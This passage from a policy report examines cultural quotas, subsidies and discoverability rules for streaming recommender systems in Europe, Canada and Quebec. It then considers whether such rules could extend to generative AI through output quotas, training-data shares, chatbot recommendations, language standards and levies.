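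The evidence on consumption is weaker, and the evidence on diversity is weaker still. A quota can put a work on a screen, but audiences decide whether to watch it, and most quotas let firms fill the domestic share with whatever is already popular or cheapest. Where quotas widened the range of works, as with French rap, they gave firms a reason to look for something new. France did this deliberately by requiring new artists and releases, while a general national quota does it only by chance.

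Subsidies, unlike quotas, pay for works that the market would not finance. A fund can choose a first film, a documentary in a minority language or a new film by a director whose last one failed. Denmark has no screen quota but has supported its films with public money for decades, and they have often taken about a quarter of the national box office. That is a good share for a country of six million people with its own language, though a strong film school and a loyal audience also helped.

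Subsidies do not guarantee viewers either. In *The Real Impact of Subsidies on the Film Industry* (2017), Patrick Messerlin and Parc compared France with South Korea and found little sign that heavier French subsidies had made French films more attractive to audiences. Supporters could answer that audience size is the wrong test, because subsidies exist to pay for films that few people would otherwise finance. But if subsidies go to the same producers year after year, they protect an industry without adding much variety.

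Quotas and subsidies also differ in who pays. A quota costs the treasury almost nothing beyond enforcement, because cinemas, stations and their audiences bear the cost. A subsidy appears in the budget, where a finance minister can cut it. Quotas therefore appeal to governments with little money, but they are of limited use to a country that makes only a few films a year. A quota needs enough works to fill the reserved space, as Britain's experience in 1948 suggests.

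Governments often combine quotas with funds or investment duties. South Korea kept a smaller quota and added a fund. Britain's 1938 Act moved towards an investment duty by rewarding distributors for what they spent on a film. Modern investment duties go further, because a streaming service cannot meet them by buying old documentaries. Someone must still decide whose works qualify, because a service required to invest in "European" productions can spend most of the money in Madrid.

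## How do discoverability rules apply to recommender systems, and do they work?

A catalogue quota determines which films a streaming service must stock. Discoverability rules concern the next step, when the service picks a few dozen titles out of several thousand for a user's home page. Some are prominence duties, while others deal with search results or with the apps that come installed on a new television. These rules rarely mention recommender systems, but in practice they regulate recommender output, because on most large services a recommender system makes much of the selection that determines what users notice.

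### Europe's prominence duty

Article 13 of the European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive pairs its catalogue quota with a duty to ensure the prominence of European works. The article doesn't define prominence, but the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose and aren't binding, give examples. Besides the dedicated section mentioned earlier, a service can let users search for European works, feature them in its advertising, or reserve a minimum share of its banners for them. None of these requires changing a personalized ranking. A service could add a row of European films near the bottom of the home page and leave every other row as it was.

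Member states can require more. Nordicity's *Audience at the centre* (2026), a consultancy's study for the Canadian broadcasting regulator, describes France as combining high catalogue quotas with concrete interface requirements, and Ireland as preferring flexible principles. Germany requires services with "public value" to be easy to find on devices. Outside the EU, Australia is introducing a rule that televisions must carry the apps of free-to-air broadcasters. Device rules can matter a lot, because pre-installed apps and remote-control buttons determine which catalogues people come across first. But these rules promote whole services and don't affect what Netflix recommends inside its app.

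The EU duty also excludes some of the largest recommender systems. Article 13 applies to on-demand video services that choose their own catalogues. It does not cover YouTube or TikTok as platforms, although a professional channel on one of them may count as a separate service. The directive does not cover music streaming. In January 2024, the European Parliament called for rules on the visibility of European music, but its resolution was not binding.

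### Canada's tailored rules

Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 comes closer to regulating recommendation directly. Online services "shall clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages, and their controls must generate results that allow people to discover it (quoted in Karadeglija, 2026, *The CRTC will go ahead with Cancon rules the U.S. opposes*). These are aims of Canadian broadcasting policy, and a particular service has specific duties only once the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), sets conditions for it under section 9.1(1)(e) of the amended Broadcasting Act.

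Section 9.1(8) limits that power by forbidding any discoverability order that would "require the use of a specific computer algorithm or source code", according to the text published by the Department of Justice Canada. So the CRTC could not tell a music service to replace its neural network with a graph-based method, even though the neural network harmed local artists far more in the Last.fm simulation described earlier. It probably could require Canadian songs to make up a certain share of recommendations and leave the method to the company's engineers. Ian Scott, then the CRTC's chair, told senators roughly this in 2022, and critics replied that ordering a result is just another way of regulating the algorithm. The critics have a point, but the distinction has some practical value because a company that chooses its own method can look for the one its users will mind least. A target that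 only one algorithm could meet would be much easier to challenge.

The regulator has not set such a target. Its policy of 21 May 2026 treats works as discoverable if they are available and visible to audiences, including people who are not looking for them (CRTC, 2026). This is broader than the usual meaning of discoverability because it also covers people who are already looking for the works. A service that fixed its search function would therefore make Canadian works more discoverable in the CRTC's sense, even if it didn't introduce anyone to a singer they didn't already know.

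The CRTC considered common targets premature because the industry has no accepted way to measure visibility and services use different definitions of a Canadian work. Each service is instead supposed to propose measurable commitments, which the CRTC will write into individual conditions. Services will start by measuring how visible Canadian works are now and how much people play them. The CRTC can tighten the conditions if a service's efforts fail. It expects to review the scheme after three years of measurement and may then adopt industry-wide rules.

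The CRTC's examples of good practice go further than Europe's. Canadian works should appear in general categories and playlists, not only in "Canada-specific silos", and users should be able to filter recommendations for works originally made in French. Many foreign services opposed detailed obligations, arguing that they already promote Canadian works. If there had to be rules, they wanted them set individually for each service, and the CRTC largely took that approach.

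The next stage has no public timetable. BNN Bloomberg's *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (2026) reported that the CRTC confirmed in August that it would proceed, even though the rules had contributed to the end of trade talks with the United States. It was still settling the dates. Legree's *Liberal MPs promise streamers will still have to fund Cancon* (2026) reported in October that the government was working on a new policy direction to the CRTC. That debate has been mostly about money. In June ministers told the CRTC to review its decision to triple streaming services' financial contributions, and by November the culture minister would not say when the services would have to pay, according to Van Dyk's *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay* (2026). More than three years after the Act took effect, its duty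 to recommend Canadian works apparently still imposes no specific requirements on any streaming service.

### Quebec's law and the Canadian constitution

Quebec's National Assembly adopted the province's own law, Bill 109, in December 2025 with support from all parties. The law requires streaming services to register with the province and to offer interfaces that users can easily set to French. It also allows the government to regulate the presence, proportion, promotion and discoverability of original French-language works. Nordicity adds that the law covers access through devices and allows substitute measures, so a company might be able to meet its obligations in another way.

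The law protects a language rather than a nationality. On an ordinary reading, a series made in French in Paris would count and an English-language film made in Montreal would not. A language rule avoids some of the problems with nationality rules, but a service could comply by promoting popular imports from France while ignoring Quebec's film-makers.

Bill 109 was not yet in force in August 2026. According to Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, the government still had to create an oversight office and decide which platforms to cover and what to require of them. In *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S. in Opposing the Quebec Online*, Geist (2026) repeats his earlier judgement that the law is "unconstitutional, unnecessary, and unworkable". He argues that it is unconstitutional because it intrudes on broadcasting, which belongs to the federal parliament. He expects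 a legal challenge if the law takes effect, and thinks the federal government will almost certainly support the challenge. He also considers the power to set a proportion of French-language works to be effectively a quota, which services could meet by cutting English-language titles.

Precedent mostly supports Geist on jurisdiction. In 1932, Canada's highest court of appeal at the time gave the federal parliament authority over radio, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that Quebec could not license even local cable television companies. The Online Streaming Act now regulates streaming services as part of the same broadcasting system, and Bill 109 would cover the same companies' catalogues and home pages.

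Quebec can reply that courts look at a law's main purpose, and that a provincial law may incidentally affect a federally regulated business. The Supreme Court accepted this in another 1978 case, when it upheld Quebec's ban on cartoons in advertising aimed at children, even though the ban restricted what Kellogg's could show on television. Provinces may also regulate language in fields they control, such as consumer protection and local commerce. On this view, Bill 109 is a law about Quebecers' access to culture in their own language. Its defenders can add that the federal parliament cannot expand its constitutional powers by defining streaming as broadcasting.

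This reply works better for some parts of the law than for others. A requirement to offer menus in French resembles Quebec's existing rules on product labels and software. A requirement to fill part of a catalogue or home page with French-language works regulates a streaming service's core business. The Kellogg's precedent helps less there, because the ban in that case applied to the advertiser and not to the broadcaster. Even a streaming service that fell outside the constitutional meaning of broadcasting could come under federal jurisdiction as a communications business that crosses provincial borders. A court might well uphold the interface rules and strike down the rest. The 2005 Convention would not settle the matter, because it leaves the division of powers to each federation's constitution.

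### What a duty does to a ranking

Before Quebec's October 2026 election, the Parti Québécois proposed requiring 30 per cent French-language content on large platforms, according to *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone* (Plante, 2026). Such a quota could apply to the titles in a catalogue, the titles on the home page, or the titles people play, and the French-language share can differ widely among the three.

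Suppose a home page has five slots. The recommender system gives each work a relevance score, which is the estimated chance that the user will play the work after noticing it. Five foreign works score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and two domestic works score 0.72 and 0.60. Without a discoverability rule, the system shows the five works with the highest scores, which add up to 4.02. One of the five is domestic.

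A new rule requires two domestic works. The system replaces the foreign work that scores 0.75 with the domestic one that scores 0.60, so total relevance falls by less than 4 per cent, to 3.87. The loss is small because the two works have similar scores. If the second domestic work scored only 0.20, the loss would be almost 14 per cent, so the same rule reduces relevance much more in a country, genre or year with few suitable works.

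The rule does not determine the order of the works. People pay less attention to works further down a list, and researchers often model this by giving each position a weight of 1/log2(rank + 1). The five slots then have weights of about 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. If the two domestic works take the last two slots, they fill 40 per cent of the list but receive only about 28 per cent of the attention (0.82 of a total weight of 2.95).

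If a work's chance of being played is its attention weight multiplied by its relevance score, the domestic works receive an even smaller share of plays, about 23 per cent. The table compares this arrangement with two others.

| Arrangement | Domestic share of slots | Domestic share of attention | Domestic share of plays | Total plays (no rule = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20% | 13% | 11% | 100 |
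| Domestic works in the last two slots | 40% | 28% | 23% | 98 |
| Better domestic work first, the other last | 40% | 47% | 42% | 94 |

The second and third arrangements both satisfy the rule about slots, although one gives domestic works nearly twice as many plays as the other. If the law instead required domestic works to get 40 per cent of the attention within this list, one of them would have to take the top slot, because even the second and third slots together get only 38 per cent. The service would lose about 6 per cent of its plays instead of 2 per cent.

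### Slots, attention or plays?

A rule that reserves recommendation slots for certain works is the easiest kind to write and check, but also the easiest to evade. A service that wants to give up as little as possible will put those works at the bottom of the list or in a row that few people scroll down to.

A rule about attention, or exposure, is closer to the meaning of prominence and holds a company responsible for something it controls. Such a rule requires an agreed definition of when a user has seen a title. The advertising industry already counts an online display advertisement as viewable when at least half of it is on screen for a second. A similar test would stop a service from counting titles that load below the visible part of the page.

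The law would also have to specify whether the target applies to each user or to the average across users. With an average, a service can show domestic works to the people most likely to enjoy them, so it loses fewer plays. But it could reach an average of 40 per cent by showing half of its users 80 per cent domestic works and the other half none. People who already like domestic films would see more of them, while those who had never tried one would be no more likely to come across one. An average target with a modest minimum for every user would prevent the most uneven results.

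A culture ministry ultimately wants people to watch and listen to domestic works, and the CRTC lists viewing and listening targets among the commitments a service might make. A binding target would punish a company for its users' tastes, or for a year in which domestic studios released little that people liked. It would also encourage the company to rely on autoplay, or on a single domestic star who is already popular.

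Exposure therefore seems the best basis for a binding rule, while plays can help diagnose problems. If domestic works get more exposure but no more plays, the system may be showing them to the wrong people, or people may not want them. Neither figure measures diversity, since one artist could account for the whole domestic share of either. A regulator that cares about balance would need a second target, such as a minimum effective number of domestic artists among the works that users see.

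### How a regulator could check

A company's own logs are the best evidence of whether discoverability rules work. A streaming service can record which titles it showed, where they appeared on the screen and what the user did next. A regulator could ask for totals by origin, language and position. The Broadcasting Act already lets the CRTC demand audience data, as long as the information could not identify an individual. Under the 2026 policy, though, the services will calculate and report the figures themselves, so someone else needs to check them.

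Inspectors could do that by opening test accounts in several cities, giving them different viewing histories, and recording what appears on their home pages. To estimate a domestic share of about 28 per cent to within 2 percentage points, they would need roughly 1,900 independent observations. Twenty accounts with 100 titles each would not be enough, because the titles shown to a single account resemble one another. Artificial histories also differ from those of real people, and a company that recognized the test accounts could recommend more domestic titles to them than to its customers. Volunteers who share copies of their own home pages would avoid both problems, but they may not be typical users either.

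Logs and test accounts are of little use unless someone has labelled the works by origin. Film and television have international identification numbers, but the Canadian producers' association, Apple and the telecommunications company Telus all told the CRTC that no trusted source links those numbers to Canadian certification. Several companies therefore decide for themselves what to promote as Canadian. Missing labels also make the domestic share hard to measure. If 20 per cent of the titles users see are known to be domestic, 50 per cent are known to be foreign and 30 per cent have no label, the true domestic share could be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent. Music has a similar problem, as the missing labels in the Deezer data from Brazil showed.

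The CRTC plans a voluntary working group on labels for film and television, and is developing an open database of Canadian music. Commissioner Bram Abramson dissented from the policy because he thought this work should come first. He would have asked companies for details of their data within 45 days and commissioned six technical reports over three years. Without common definitions and metrics, he argued, the CRTC would end up negotiating with each platform on terms that nobody could compare.

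Abramson acknowledged that standards adopted too early could lock in mistakes, the risk the majority wanted to avoid. Apple, Amazon and Google also warned that labelling duties could be burdensome. But Abramson has the better argument about timing. If a service measures its starting point with one definition of "Canadian" and its progress with another, three years of reports may not show whether anything improved.

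Europe has stronger tools for inspecting recommender systems, but they come from a different law and mostly apply to different companies. The Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online platforms, which distribute material their users upload. All but the smallest platforms must explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube and TikTok, must also offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling the user. These larger platforms must assess the risks their systems pose to society, pay for an independent audit every year, and give approved researchers access to data on those risks.

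The two European laws are poorly matched because they impose different duties on different kinds of service. Netflix must give European works prominence, but it is not an online platform under the Digital Services Act because it chooses its own catalogue. YouTube must open its recommender system to outside scrutiny but has no general duty to promote European works. The Act's list of risks includes harm to media pluralism and other fundamental rights, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU to respect cultural and linguistic diversity. A researcher could try to base a request for data on those provisions, although the list does not mention cultural diversity by name.

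The option without profiling might even disadvantage local culture, because a platform with no information about a user may recommend whatever is popular. In the Last.fm simulation, a simple popularity list reduced the local share of recommendations more than any personalized method did. Giving users more control is good in itself, but it is not a substitute for a prominence duty.

### What prominence does to viewing and listening

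There is good evidence that placement affects what people play. *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), by Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, then at Netflix, reported that recommendations influenced about 80 per cent of the hours people watched, with search accounting for the rest. This is the company's own estimate, and many of those viewers would have found something similar without recommendations. *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* (2018), by the economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel, estimated that a place on Spotify's largest playlist, Today's Top Hits, added almost 20 million streams to a song's total.

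*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) provides firmer causal evidence from a randomized experiment on Spotify. Users who saw personalized podcast recommendations streamed about 29 per cent more podcasts than users who saw podcasts popular among people of similar age and sex. This suggests that a service could promote domestic works more effectively by choosing different ones for each user than by showing everyone the same official selection.

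Prominence may bring people to a work without making them like it. In *The Power of Rankings* (2018), Raluca Ursu used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. Hotels near the top received more clicks, but position did not affect whether customers who clicked on a hotel then booked it. Choosing a film is different, partly because subscribers can try one at no extra cost, but the result suggests that regulators should check whether people finish promoted films as well as whether they start them.

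All of this evidence concerns placements that companies chose for their own reasons. Today's Top Hits is effective partly because millions of people follow it expecting songs they will like, and they might not trust a compulsory row of domestic songs as much. There is much less evidence on placements required by law. As noted earlier, EU works' share of viewing on streaming services has been fairly stable since 2020, the deadline for member states to put the directive's rules into national law. This is not encouraging, but some states were late, the duty is weak in many states, and the share might otherwise have fallen. Canada has no results yet because services there have not established their baselines.

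UNESCO's figures do not measure what people watch or hear either. The increase from 60 to 80 per cent mentioned earlier is in the share of parties with policies on access or discoverability.

### When users skip what the law promotes

Streaming companies told Nordicity that strict quotas or interference with recommendation systems could backfire. The usual explanation is that when users ignore works that a law has pushed onto their home pages, the system lowers those works' scores and shows them less often wherever the law allows. Domestic films would then appear almost only in the slots the law requires.

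Part of this effect is a measurement error that engineers can correct. In the example above, the domestic work with a score of 0.60 sits in the fifth slot, where the attention weight is 0.39, so users play it about 23 per cent of the time. A system that ignored position would cut its score from 0.60 to 0.23, although the work is as appealing as before. The same would happen to the best foreign work, whose play rate would fall from 90 to about 35 per cent in the fifth slot. Dividing the play rate by the attention weight corrects for position and brings the domestic work back to 0.60. A company could also leave compulsory placements out of its retraining data, but then it would never learn that users had liked some of them.

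The corrections do not help if people really dislike the work. In that case the system is right to lower its score, and a regulator that insists on keeping the work near the top makes the service worse for its users. But a score may also be low because the system has little information, especially about a new or obscure singer. About 120,000 new tracks reach Spotify every day, according to Nordicity, so there is little chance to find out what listeners think of most songs. A duty to display some of them provides evidence the system would not otherwise collect, and some scores will rise as a result.

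Surveys offer only indirect evidence on whether viewers would reject domestic works. Hathout's *60% of Canadians can identify CanCon on traditional and online services* reports a CRTC-commissioned survey in which 60 per cent of Canadians said they could identify Canadian programmes when looking for something to watch, and 25 per cent said they could not. A larger majority said they chose programmes for their entertainment value and quality. Nearly half of the focus-group participants said that a programme's country of origin did not matter to them. Focus groups are not representative, and the fieldwork for the CRTC's *Perceptions of Canadian Programming and News* dates from late 2024. But if many viewers are indifferent to origin, they have no particular reason to skip a Canadian thriller placed among other thrillers, or to open a row labelled "Canadian". This supports the CRTC's preference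 for general categories over separate sections.

Companies' incentives may be a harder problem than viewers' tastes. A company that opposes a rule can comply by showing the same unsuitable film to everybody, then cite the poor results as proof that the rule failed. To detect this, an auditor could compare how well the service matches domestic and foreign works to its users, and check whether it recommends domestic works less often in the slots the rule doesn't cover.

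### Creators with an audience abroad

Supporters argue that small cultures need discoverability to survive. In IFCCD and CDCE's *Promoting our Cultures in the Digital Age* (2024), the record of a conference in Quebec City, Guillaume Prieur calls it one of the most crucial projects for ensuring that all cultural expressions are visible. Some creators fear that discoverability rules would make their work less visible. During the debate on the Online Streaming Act, YouTube argued that promoting Canadian videos to Canadians who did not want them could lower the videos' ranking everywhere. YouTube has said that about 90 per cent of the viewing time of Canadian channels comes from other countries, so a lower ranking abroad could greatly reduce their audience.

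Suppose a platform shows a Canadian comedian's video 10,000 times abroad to people who like that kind of comedy, and 30 per cent of them play it. A new rule adds 5,000 showings to less interested Canadians, of whom 10 per cent play it. The overall rate falls to about 23 per cent. If the platform ranks videos by a single worldwide rate, a rule meant to help the comedian in Canada may reduce their audience abroad. If it calculates rates separately by country, or for groups of similar users, the Canadian showings need not affect the foreign ranking. A personalized system should separate the two audiences at least partly, but companies publish too little for outsiders to tell how completely.

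Discoverability rules are now fairly unlikely to harm individual video creators in Canada, because in 2023 the government directed the CRTC not to impose requirements on platforms in respect of social media creators' programmes. Musicians on streaming services have no such assurance, and the effect on them depends on where their listeners are. If a rule increased domestic plays by 20 per cent, a singer with half of her plays at home would lose plays overall only if her foreign plays fell by more than 20 per cent, while a singer with a tenth of her plays at home would lose overall if her foreign plays fell by more than about 2 per cent.

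Canadian artists could also lose reach abroad if other countries copied the rule. If France, Germany and Brazil all reserved space for their own songs, a Canadian singer would have fewer places to compete for in each. Language-based rules would soften this for some artists, since a singer from Quebec could count towards a French-language target in France. The CRTC wants services to consider global as well as domestic audiences, but none of its example measures deals specifically with plays in other countries. A service could report those plays alongside its Canadian figures, and a drop after a new rule took effect would be an early sign that the objection was right.

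## Could quotas and discoverability rules be applied to generative AI?

Quotas and discoverability rules need a list of works and a way to tell which are domestic. A streaming service has the list, and its labels usually give some idea of origin. A generative model has neither, because it writes each text on request, and often nobody else reads it.

A government could still apply quotas and discoverability rules to other parts of the process, such as the data a developer collects or the revenue from a chatbot.

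| Tool | Who would have to comply | How a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of training data | The model's developer | Audit the training collection |
| Minimum share of outputs | The company that runs the chatbot | Send test requests and classify the answers |
| Prominence in recommendations | The company that runs the chatbot | Send test requests and look up the titles in a register |
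| Performance standard for each language | The developer or the chatbot company | Set the model an exam in each language |
| Levy | Companies with enough revenue in the country | Inspect their accounts |
| Duty to measure and report diversity | Large chatbot companies | Let outside researchers repeat the measurements |

The company that develops a model often runs the chatbot too, but a bookshop can rent a model and write instructions for it. The bookshop could then control which books the chatbot recommends, but not the data used to train the model.

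### Where does a generated story come from?

A film's nationality is permanently set by the people and companies that made it, so officials need to certify it only once. The free music database that the CRTC (2026) launched in October works for a similar reason, since broadcasters can look up a song because it stays the same.

Suppose a French woman in Lyon asks an American chatbot for a story in French set in Dakar. Its origin depends on the test.

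| Possible test | Origin of the story |
|---|---|
| Nationality of the person who asked | France |
| Home country of the developer | United States |
| Location of the computers | Wherever the company had spare capacity |
| Language | Any French-speaking country |
| Characters and setting | Senegal |
| Authors of the training data | Most of the world |

A quota would need a test for which AI-generated stories count as domestic. If the test were the user's nationality, almost every story that French people requested would count as French, and the quota would change nothing. If it were the developer's nationality, an American chatbot could never comply, however much it wrote about Lyon. The location of the computers is a poor test because a company can move them, and the origin of the training data is a poor one because nobody can reliably trace a story back to particular works. Language is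 easy to check and would suit Slovenia, but it would not help Ireland or Senegal distinguish their own culture from that of a larger country with the same language. A test based on characters and setting is workable but, as the example of the 1,000 stories below shows, easy to satisfy with clichés.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, told the Canadian regulator that determining the nationality of AI outputs is impractical. Its members would benefit if regulators agreed, but it is probably right about text that a model generates with little human direction. When a person has shaped the work, the law can use that person's nationality instead.

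### What counts as domestic when AI helped to make it?

In a November 2025 policy on film and television, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC (2025), decided that humans should fill the key creative positions that make a production Canadian. They may use AI as a tool if they keep creative control. The Directors Guild of Canada and several unions had asked for humans to come first. A group of independent broadcasters argued that AI material should not matter as long as the people using the tool were Canadian, and the company behind the Weather Network wanted its AI-assisted avatar to count as Canadian content. The CRTC concluded that these submissions contained no clear policy proposals, so it adopted a principle without detailed rules.

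The principle works through a points system, which will apply once new regulations are in force. A live-action production earns two points each for a Canadian director and screenwriter, and one each for several other roles, such as composer. To qualify, it generally needs 60 per cent of the points available to it, or 80 per cent if Canadians own half the copyright or less. McCarthy Tétrault's *CRTC Signals Human-First Approach to AI in Canadian Content Certification* (2026) interprets the policy to mean that a role filled by AI earns no points but does not disqualify the production.

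The CRTC's scoring rules may let a producer make a film officially Canadian by replacing a foreign composer with AI. The CRTC leaves positions that a production does not use out of the total. A film might earn five of nine available points with a Canadian director, screenwriter and lead actor. If the composer is foreign, the film scores 5 out of 9, or 55.6 per cent, and fails. If the composer is an AI and the position counts as unused, the film scores 5 out of 8, or 62.5 per cent, and passes. The policy's short passage on AI leaves unclear whether the position would count as unused, but the regulations could settle this by keeping AI-filled positions in the total.

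McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, raises two other questions: how much AI a person can use and still be in control, and whether a model built in Canada and trained on Canadian works deserves different treatment. It also sees singling out AI as a departure from technological neutrality, since the move from hand-drawn to digital animation affected jobs too. The comparison is only partly fair, because digital animation still needed animators, whose nationality the CRTC could check, while a generative model may leave it with nobody to check.

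AI-generated songs can more easily satisfy rules based on language. France's broadcasting regulator, Arcom, treats a song as French if more than half of its sung text is in French or a regional language of France, according to CNM's *DM Radio 2024 Methodologie et obligations de diffusion* (2025). The CRTC has a similar practice for French-language songs. Neither definition depends on who wrote the words, so a generated song with French vocals would seem to qualify. Generated songs might also help a French station meet the part of its quota reserved for new artists and releases, because a generator can supply new releases every day.

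Canada could face a similar problem with its target for emerging artists. In a consultation on audio policy, the CRTC proposed to treat Canadian artists as emerging for 48 months after the initial release of their first song with an international recording code. Unless the definition also required human members, a company could always have an emerging artist to offer by inventing a new band every year.

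Both countries have been reviewing these rules. At a hearing on 18 September 2025, Canada's CRTC considered whether to update its definitions of Canadian songs, emerging artists and French-language music (*Transcription, Audience du 18 septembre 2025*). In France, Arcom and the national music centre closed a consultation on music discovery in February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Arcom and CNM closes consultation on inquiry into discovery, exhibition, and publishing* lists AI development among the activities the consultation covered.

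### A thousand stories with a maple leaf

The CRTC's points system also shows a risk of quotas on outputs. A production can earn a bonus point for Canadian characters and settings if all its lead characters are identifiably Canadian and the whole story takes place in an identified part of Canada. A landmark is enough to identify the place. This test does little harm when it is worth one point among many and Canadians must still fill the main positions. But if a generated story has no human author, its characters and setting could become the only criteria for deciding whether it counts as Canadian.

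Suppose 1,000 people in Canada ask a chatbot for a story, and a law requires 30 per cent of the stories to be Canadian. The company meets the quota by adding a hidden instruction to three requests in ten to make the story Canadian. The model responds with 300 versions of the same story, in which a girl loses her dog on a frozen lake and a hockey team helps her find it.

If the stories were spread evenly over 40 plots before the rule, the effective number of plots was 40. Under the rule, 300 of the 1,000 stories share one plot and the other 700 are spread evenly over the original 40, so each of those has a share of 1.75 per cent. The squared shares add up to about 0.102 (0.09 + 0.012), so the effective number falls to about 10, a loss of about three-quarters of the diversity even though the company has met its quota.

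In this example, the quota adds diversity if the model starts with five plots or fewer and reduces it if the model starts with six or more. For a model with only three plots, adding the tale of the lost dog would raise the effective number from 3 to about 3.9. Some models are that repetitive on some topics, as the metaphors for time showed. But if a government wants more plots, it makes more sense to ask for them directly than to ask for more Canadian content.

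Film producers have also met quotas with cheap, formulaic work, such as the British quota quickies. But critics and audiences could compare those films and complain, whereas a chatbot user sees one story and cannot see the other 299. A foreign story also doesn't take a place from a Canadian one, because the chatbot can write both. Instead, the quota can conflict with what users ask for. If 800 of the 1,000 users ask for a story set in a particular foreign country, the company cannot reach 30 per cent without ignoring some of their requests.

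A regulator could limit a domestic-content quota to open-ended requests and check compliance with test accounts. About 900 independent answers would be enough to estimate a domestic share of 30 per cent to within 3 percentage points. To prevent a system from meeting the quota by repeating one domestic story, the regulator would also have to set a minimum effective number of domestic plots, and officials would have to decide which stories count as different.

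Quotas make more sense once someone publishes the AI output. A generated song on a streaming service has a title, an uploader and a place in a catalogue, so a regulator can decide whether to count it as domestic or exclude it. But the CRTC is sceptical of quotas even for streaming, and wrote in its audio consultation that content requirements "do not appear to work in an online context". Canadian radio stations must generally devote at least 35 per cent of their popular music to Canadian songs, while Canadian artists had 10.2 per cent of streams among the 10,000 most-streamed songs in Canada in 2023. If the CRTC will not impose a quota on existing songs, whose origin it can look up, it is unlikely to impose one on stories that an AI has yet to generate.

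### Could a quota apply to training data?

Training data would be easier to regulate than outputs, because much of it consists of works that people made and an auditor can look up. Crismani (2025), in *The Risks of “Cultural Invisibility” in the Age of AI*, proposes public registers of the cultural sources developers use, along with ways to trace those sources and obtain communities' consent. A legislature could go further and require a minimum share of domestic works in training data.

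Even a 1 per cent quota for training text would be impractical for small countries. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a large model may learn from 15 trillion of them. One per cent of that is 150 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 1.4 million books of 80,000 words each, and a language with two million speakers is unlikely to have that many. To meet the quota, the developer could repeat the texts it has, translate foreign ones by machine or have another model write new ones. Crismani warns that models trained mainly on generated text lose variety with each generation, a process known as model collapse, and wants policies to require verified human works. Without that requirement, a quota could encourage developers to train on generated text.

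National quotas for training data could also add up to more than 100 per cent. Netflix can offer one catalogue in Slovenia and another in France, but a developer usually trains one model for both. If each of the 27 EU countries demanded 5 per cent of the training data, the total would be 135 per cent. Requiring a fixed amount of text would be more realistic than requiring a share. A country could, for example, require developers to include a public collection of its literature if the rights holders agree.

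To enforce a training-data quota, an auditor would have to check both the size of each source and how often the developer used it, since a developer can include a national library and barely train on it. Nobody can predict how much a given amount of Slovenian text would change the stories a model generates, especially if later training narrows them again. Developers may also have finished training a model abroad before it reaches the country. A state could bar non-compliant models from its market, but its citizens might then lose a useful tool because of a dispute about training data.

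### When a chatbot recommends a film

Discoverability rules fit much better when a chatbot recommends existing works. The Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT, asked for the best television series, mostly named Anglo-American hits. Each of those series has a title and a country of origin, and the answer, like a home page, has limited space.

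The company that runs the chatbot would be responsible for meeting the quota. A regulator could send the chatbot several hundred open-ended requests in the local languages, match the titles in its answers to a register of domestic works, and count how often those works appear and how high they rank. A 30 per cent target could not apply exactly to each answer, because a chatbot may name only three films, and one domestic film out of three is 33 per cent. If the target were averaged over many answers, the rule would also need a minimum for every user, as on a home page.

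The duty should apply only when promoting local content fits the user's request. Someone who asks for a Japanese horror film has already chosen a country. The same limit should apply to the sources a chatbot cites. When it answers a medical question, a source's accuracy matters more than its nationality. It has more scope to cite local reviewers and publishers when someone asks what to read this summer.

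A chatbot's answer can undermine a discoverability rule in ways that a streaming service's row of posters cannot. It can list a Canadian film first but describe it as slow and depressing. An auditor could compare how the chatbot describes domestic and foreign films that received similar reviews, although this is harder to do fairly than counting titles. The chatbot may also invent a domestic film, so a regulator should count only titles in its own register.

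Existing law probably covers only some chatbots that recommend works. If a streaming service builds an assistant into its app, the assistant helps people find programmes there, so Canada's duty to promote and recommend Canadian programming should apply to it. A general chatbot that names a film does not transmit it, and the Broadcasting Act's definition of a program excludes images made up mostly of text. The European prominence duty likewise applies to services that offer programmes, and a chatbot that only talks about them does not easily fit that category. Legislatures would therefore need to extend the duty to companies that recommend works without distributing them, which is a fairly small change compared with creating a way to assign nationality to stories.

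### Language standards, levies and reports

A performance standard would require a model to work acceptably in each of a country's languages. Examiners could test whether it responds appropriately to requests, writes correctly and gets basic facts about local culture right. This avoids the origin problem, because the language of an answer is usually obvious.

The standard has to be a fixed score rather than a percentage of the English score. Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 in English and 72 in Slovenian, and the law requires the Slovenian score to be at least 90 per cent of the English one. The developer could comply by raising the Slovenian score to 81 or by letting the English score fall to 80. A fixed minimum of 81 in Slovenian would rule out the second option. Developers might still train their models for the exam, so examiners would have to keep the questions secret and replace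 them regularly, which is expensive for a small language with few qualified examiners. A company could also withdraw the language altogether, leaving its speakers worse off. Governments could reduce that risk by making the standard a condition of public contracts instead of a condition of offering the service.

A model can meet the standard and still give every user the same story in excellent Slovenian. The standard would improve access by helping people use AI in their own language, which may be worth more to them than a quota, but it would need a separate test of diversity.

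A levy would fit into existing law more simply. The CRTC is introducing one for broadcasting groups with Canadian revenues of at least C$100 million. They will pay 1.55 per cent of their audiovisual revenues into a fund for services the CRTC considers exceptionally important. At that rate, a chatbot company with C$500 million in Canadian revenue would pay C$7.75 million. But people also use chatbots to write code and summarize contracts. If cultural uses accounted for 5 per cent of the revenue and the levy covered only those, the company would pay C$387,500. The company would know far more than the regulator about how customers use its chatbot, so a lower rate on all revenue might be easier to enforce.

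Crismani wants part of the revenue from generated works to return to culture because the models depend on human works. A fund could spend it on local films, recordings in a small language or openly licensed training data. The fund would choose people and projects, so it would not have to decide where a chatbot's answer came from. But the chatbot itself need not change, so the levy could help finance a Slovenian novel that the chatbot never recommends.

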